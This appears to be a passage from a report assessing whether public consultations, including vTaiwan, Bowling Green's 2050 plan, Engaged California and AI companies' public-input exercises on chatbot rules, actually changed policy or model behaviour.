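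vTaiwan's organisers have said that 80 percent of 26 issues led to decisive government action, while critics have called it toothless because the government never had to follow the results. Both could be right, because a ministry that issues a guideline after a consultation has acted but may have already planned the guideline. Most of the issues were also fairly narrow questions about the digital economy.

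The process relied on ministers who wanted to use it. Official use declined after about 2018. Volunteers kept the project going, but only 104 people took part in the 2024 vote on regulating AI.

Taiwan's government has since tried choosing participants by lot. In 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought 447 people together online to discuss internet fraud and false information. They supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included such a requirement. The law came soon after the discussion and closely matched what participants supported, so their influence is more plausible here than in most of vTaiwan's cases. But fake investment advertisements featuring celebrities were already a national scandal, so legislators had other reasons to act.

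### Bowling Green's plan for 2050

In 2025, Bowling Green and the surrounding Warren County asked residents what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. Residents voted 1,034,868 times in 33 days and submitted 3,940 unique ideas, according to *What Could BG Be?*, a report by the local television station WNKY. The nearly 8,000 participants averaged about 130 votes each, enough to cover roughly 3 percent of the ideas. The county's growth forecasts imply a population of around 150,000, so about one resident in twenty took part. That is a high share for a planning exercise, although these participants were volunteers too.

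When the results came out, the organisers said that volunteers from a project called BG 2050 would use them to make recommendations to county leaders, who held the power to decide. Doug Gorman, the county's elected chief executive, told the Bowling Green Daily News that the agreement on many priorities stood out (*What Could BG Be?*, 2025).

The volunteers followed up in April 2026, when BG 2050 delivered a vision document that is "the basis for a new comprehensive plan", according to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). A comprehensive plan guides how a county uses its land as it grows, so the input has reached the people who draft policy. No road, budget or zoning rule can yet be clearly traced to any one idea in the input.

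Even when the plan is finished, it may be hard to tell whether the ideas influenced it. Some of the 3,940 ideas will match almost anything that planners write, so a match would be weak evidence of influence. A list of the ideas the volunteers passed on, and those they dropped and why, would be much more informative. Residents with rare concerns could also use it to check whether the volunteers passed those concerns on.

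The exercise had a quicker effect nationally, inspiring "We the People", a project by Google's Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*.

### Los Angeles after the fires

California's state programme, Engaged California, has completed three consultations. In the first, it asked people affected by the January 2025 Los Angeles fires what the recovery should prioritise. The state, the county, the city, utilities and federal agencies each controlled part of that recovery.

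More than 3,000 people received invitations. Participants submitted 1,289 comments, and a group of policy, disaster-relief and community leaders used generative AI to turn them into 19 policy options. Participants then discussed the options and cast 3,977 votes, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. The governor's office later spoke of "thousands of local voices", but the votes average about 209 per option, so the number of voters was in the hundreds unless most people skipped most of the options.

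Burying power lines ranked first, with average support of 92 percent, followed by better water systems for firefighting (87 percent) and stronger emergency communications (86 percent). People from the two main fire zones ranked the top needs the same way. One of the least popular options combined denser housing with faster permits, so people who wanted faster permits but not denser housing had no good way to vote on it. But a separate option to provide staff to guide residents through permitting made the top five.

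Officials said the priorities would "inform and guide" rebuilding, according to *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, from the Office of Data and Innovation, which runs the programme. That wording doesn't commit anyone to a particular action, but the state later published a list of official actions under each of the top five priorities, which is more than many consultations offer.

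Some of those actions cannot be effects of the vote. The first item under power lines is an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2025. Participants commented between March and August, so the order came before they had ranked anything. Other items are more likely to be effects, because they address details that residents complain about and officials overlook. The county plans to change its fire code so that people can rebuild while work on the water system continues, and a new procedure spares homeowners from dealing with a form about water flow. But the list does not connect either change to a comment or date the decisions.

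None of the top five priorities was specifically about renters, but the state wrote that "we listened to renters when they asked us to not leave them out" and pointed to rental assistance from a county fund. If the county provided that help because of the comments, renters gained influence that the vote would not have given them. But the fund may have already offered the assistance, in which case the state was wrong to present it as a response to renters.

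In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) sees only "a developing connection between public sentiment and government action". This is a friendly assessment, since Weinberg is a scholar at Carnegie California, which helps the state develop the programme. Weinberg also praises the exercise's speed and civility, and thinks a short text-based process suited people who were displaced and traumatised, but finds that such a process is generally not enough to resolve difficult trade-offs. Weinberg suggests giving participants a formal role next time, for example by making their recommendations the basis for legislation, and telling them about that role at the outset.

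### State employees and then the whole state

The second consultation asked California's state employees how to make government more efficient. Nearly 1,500 took part and suggested more than 2,600 ideas. According to the Office of Data and Innovation's *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects*, the organisers collected the ideas before anyone had a shared way to review them. A group of innovation fellows then built a framework for deciding which to pursue.

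The Office of Data and Innovation also dropped its plan to rank solutions and reported themes instead, because that suited the data better. It has kept a record of its prompts and model versions so that others can audit the analysis. It says the ideas are "already informing real programs" and names three examples, one of which is the innovation fellows' own programme. An employee who suggested a better hiring form could not tell from this whether anyone is changing it.

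In May 2026 the governor's office opened the third consultation to every Californian, asking how AI was affecting their work and the economy and what the government should do. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), cites the number of contributions to the first two consultations as a sign that "when people feel genuinely heard, they invest in the process". The number cannot show this, because people contributed before they could know whether anyone would listen, and they may have written a lot because they felt ignored.

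The questionnaire closed on 2 July, and small groups then met online. The state planned to choose members by lottery from people who had expressed interest, so that the groups would reflect the workforce. According to Engaged California's *What we heard*, more than 2,700 people took part in all, which is about one Californian in 14,000.

The commitment was firmer this time. An executive order of 21 May, quoted in the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*, told departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable". Participants can cite the order if a department ignores them. But it came two weeks after the questionnaire opened, and "to the extent practicable" lets each department decide how much it can incorporate. The order as quoted does not require departments to explain what they left out.

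The state published its report on 13 October. Participants most wanted to hold AI companies accountable for harm, to protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and to set rules for where and how people can use AI safely. None of these priorities is specifically about jobs, although the questionnaire was about work, so participants seem to have been able to raise other concerns. The governor's office said the recommendations would "help guide policy decisions", according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026).

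It is too early to trace any effect on policy. The announcement presented the recommendations alongside existing measures such as SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, but that law was in force before the consultation began. Newsom signed new AI protections for workers on 30 September, 13 days before the report appeared (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Officials may have read the public's answers during the summer, but without a record of who read them, those laws are not evidence that the consultation changed policy.

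Washington, D.C., consulted the public on AI policy in 2025 through Deliberation.io. Enríquez and colleagues list it among platforms built around features such as limiting how often people can comment and asking them to engage with others' views before giving their own. There is much less evidence that this consultation influenced policy than there is for California's, and no policy change can be confidently credited to it.

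### California's law on follow-up

A law signed in September 2026 makes Engaged California permanent from January 2027. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), deals with several weaknesses in the earlier rounds.

The leaders of the two legislative chambers or the state's Secretary of Government Operations choose each topic. The topic must define a clear problem and be "actionable", meaning the government could reasonably act on the outcome. Outside organisations can help fund the programme, but funders may not choose the topic or join the deliberation. The Office of Data and Innovation must seek out a diverse group of participants, including people from all economic backgrounds and from legally protected groups such as disabled people.

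The office must also report every year to the legislature's budget committee, listing all the recommendations and identifying those that need a new law or more money. For earlier deliberations, it must state whether the government implemented the recommendations and whether they helped. Few of the consultations described so far had any such duty, which should make it harder for officials to publicise early successes and say nothing about the rest.

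But the law does not require agencies to accept recommendations or to give participants their reasons for refusing. The report goes to legislators, and "not implemented" would satisfy the reporting requirement while telling a disappointed participant very little. The public also cannot choose topics, so a group that the government would prefer not to hear from depends on one of three officials to raise its concern.

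Funding is another weak point. The office only has to run a deliberation if the legislature funds it, if another state body pays, or during a state of emergency. The California Assembly's analysis for legislators, *AB 2103* (2026), expected the office to absorb its own costs. It estimated that the extra work for other agencies could plausibly cost more than $150,000 a year in total, which the bill did not fund. Agencies that have to promote a consultation from their existing budgets have a reason to do the minimum.

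### Rules for chatbots

AI companies can act on public input faster than governments because they don't need a legislature to change how a model behaves, but they are accountable to no one if they choose not to act on it.

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with enough support across opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model to judge its own answers. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should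 avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on the public constitution and a comparison model on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests and were about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias across the nine categories tested, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. The comparison shows that public input measurably changed the model, which is better evidence of influence than any government in this section can offer. However, it tested the public constitution as a whole, so it does not show which participants' statements mattered.

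That model was a research project, and Anthropic did not make it the standard version of Claude. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights taken from this research, so one concern from the public vote reached a system that many people use.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. The company consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude on the text, but it did not hold a public vote like the one in 2023. Outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier input shaped the new document. A concern for disabled users, for example, could have survived in the broader passages on care and fairness, but it no longer has a separate principle that would let readers trace it from one version to the next.

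OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. This report has already discussed two of the projects, the policy process by Konya and colleagues and the slates of statements by Fish and colleagues. OpenAI said at the start that the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being, so it did not have to adopt any of the proposals. The main result inside the company was a new team to work on collecting public input.

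In August 2025 that team published a more direct test. Over 1,000 people from 19 countries compared possible answers to sensitive questions and explained which they preferred. The team checked these preferences against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The preferences mostly matched the document. Where they differed, staff drafted changes to it, adopted some and explained why they had not adopted others.

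Participants were more willing than OpenAI to let models write political content tailored to particular audiences. The company declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but put off the change, saying it needed more research and product work first. Participants could dispute the first reason and check later whether OpenAI had done the work it cited in the second, but they could do neither with a general promise that their input would "inform" policy.

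OpenAI still chose the questions, drafted the changes and judged its own reasons. The people whose views it compared with the Spec also answered individually, so the exercise measured their preferences more than what they might have agreed on after hearing one another.

### Promises, open questions and follow-up

The cases differ in what the decision-maker promised, whether there was still something to decide, and whether anyone had the job of following up.

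| Process | Commitment | Was the question open? | Who followed up | Traceable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | Supported statements would set a meeting's agenda | Yes | Ministries | New taxi rules, partly matching |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | Volunteers would make recommendations | Yes, and very broad | Volunteers, then planners | A vision document for a new plan |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | Priorities would guide recovery | Partly, as some work had begun | Many bodies, each for its own part | Listed actions, at least one of them earlier than the vote |
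| California on AI, 2026 | Departments to use findings where practicable | Partly, as new laws came before the report | State office, with a duty to report from 2027 | None yet |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Help to pick a chatbot's rules | Yes, for a research model | Research team | A trained model and one principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | No binding promise | Yes, within OpenAI's limits | A dedicated team | Some edits, with reasons for refusals |

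Six cases can't establish which choices lead to action on public input. The two companies can show the clearest changes, but they were editing their own documents, which is far easier than burying power lines across a county. An official who already intends to act is also more likely to make a promise and put someone in charge of keeping it, so promises would go together with action even if they had no effect.

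The commitments are also useful because they give outsiders something to check. Somebody could now point out if California's departments failed to use the AI findings, whereas it is hard to say what would count as a county failing to let 3,940 ideas guide it towards 2050.

It also matters whether the question is still open. If officials have already started work on what residents most want, their agreement is good news for everyone, but the consultation can change little. The Los Angeles participants might have had more influence over a narrower question, such as which streets should get buried power lines first. That question would also have exposed conflicts between neighbourhoods that a general question about power lines hides.

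### Why officials hold back

Some officials ask for input they do not want. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, draws on nearly two decades of helping local governments involve residents. In his experience, officials gain political power from holding a meeting but very little from analysing what people said there. They also fear that listening will commit them to more than they can deliver. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it would explain why organisers often put more effort into inviting people to take part than into responding to what they say.

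Tang makes a related complaint about New York's Office of Mass Engagement, which Mayor Zohran Mamdani set up in January 2026. Mamdani asked the public to judge the office "by whether engagement changes outcomes", but according to Tang, it has so far mainly brought people to hearings and organised them behind the mayor's own priorities. His supporters could answer that voters elected him to pursue those priorities. Mobilising people for a programme that won an election is ordinary politics, but it is different from finding out what they think.

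Officials' best argument for not following public input is that it can conflict with what they were elected to do. If the town's councillors had won an election after promising to close the high street, and 50 volunteers then asked them not to, the councillors could reasonably ask why those 50 should outweigh everyone who voted. The 2,700 people who took part in California were self-selected, so they cannot tell a legislature elected by millions what the state wants. Their answers are more useful as reports of problems that the legislature can investigate.

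Officials may also lack the legal power to act on the input. A governor can instruct state departments, but the Los Angeles priorities also depended on city orders, a county fire code, utilities and federal money. Rules can even affect who takes part. Weinberg notes that the fire consultation was subject to limits on paying individuals directly, and suggests that outside partners could provide the stipends instead. Otherwise, people who cannot give up an evening without pay are likely to be missing, and officials can then cite the unrepresentative turnout as a reason to discount the result.

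A lack of technical expertise is perhaps the most common obstacle to using public input. Weinberg argued in 2026 that many public bodies cannot properly evaluate the AI tools they buy. They write vague specifications, which suppliers interpret loosely, and officials routinely waive or barely use their right to audit the software. Public-sector pay makes it hard to hire people who could do better. Such an agency may reasonably hold back from acting on the input because it does not know whether the AI summary is accurate.

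These reasons can justify refusing a request but not failing to explain the refusal, since an official who lacks the money or the legal power can tell participants so. Most of the limits are also known before anyone is invited to take part. If a council has no authority over the pharmacy's opening hours but can decide who drives to its door, it can say so in the question it asks, and residents can spend their time on what is still undecided.
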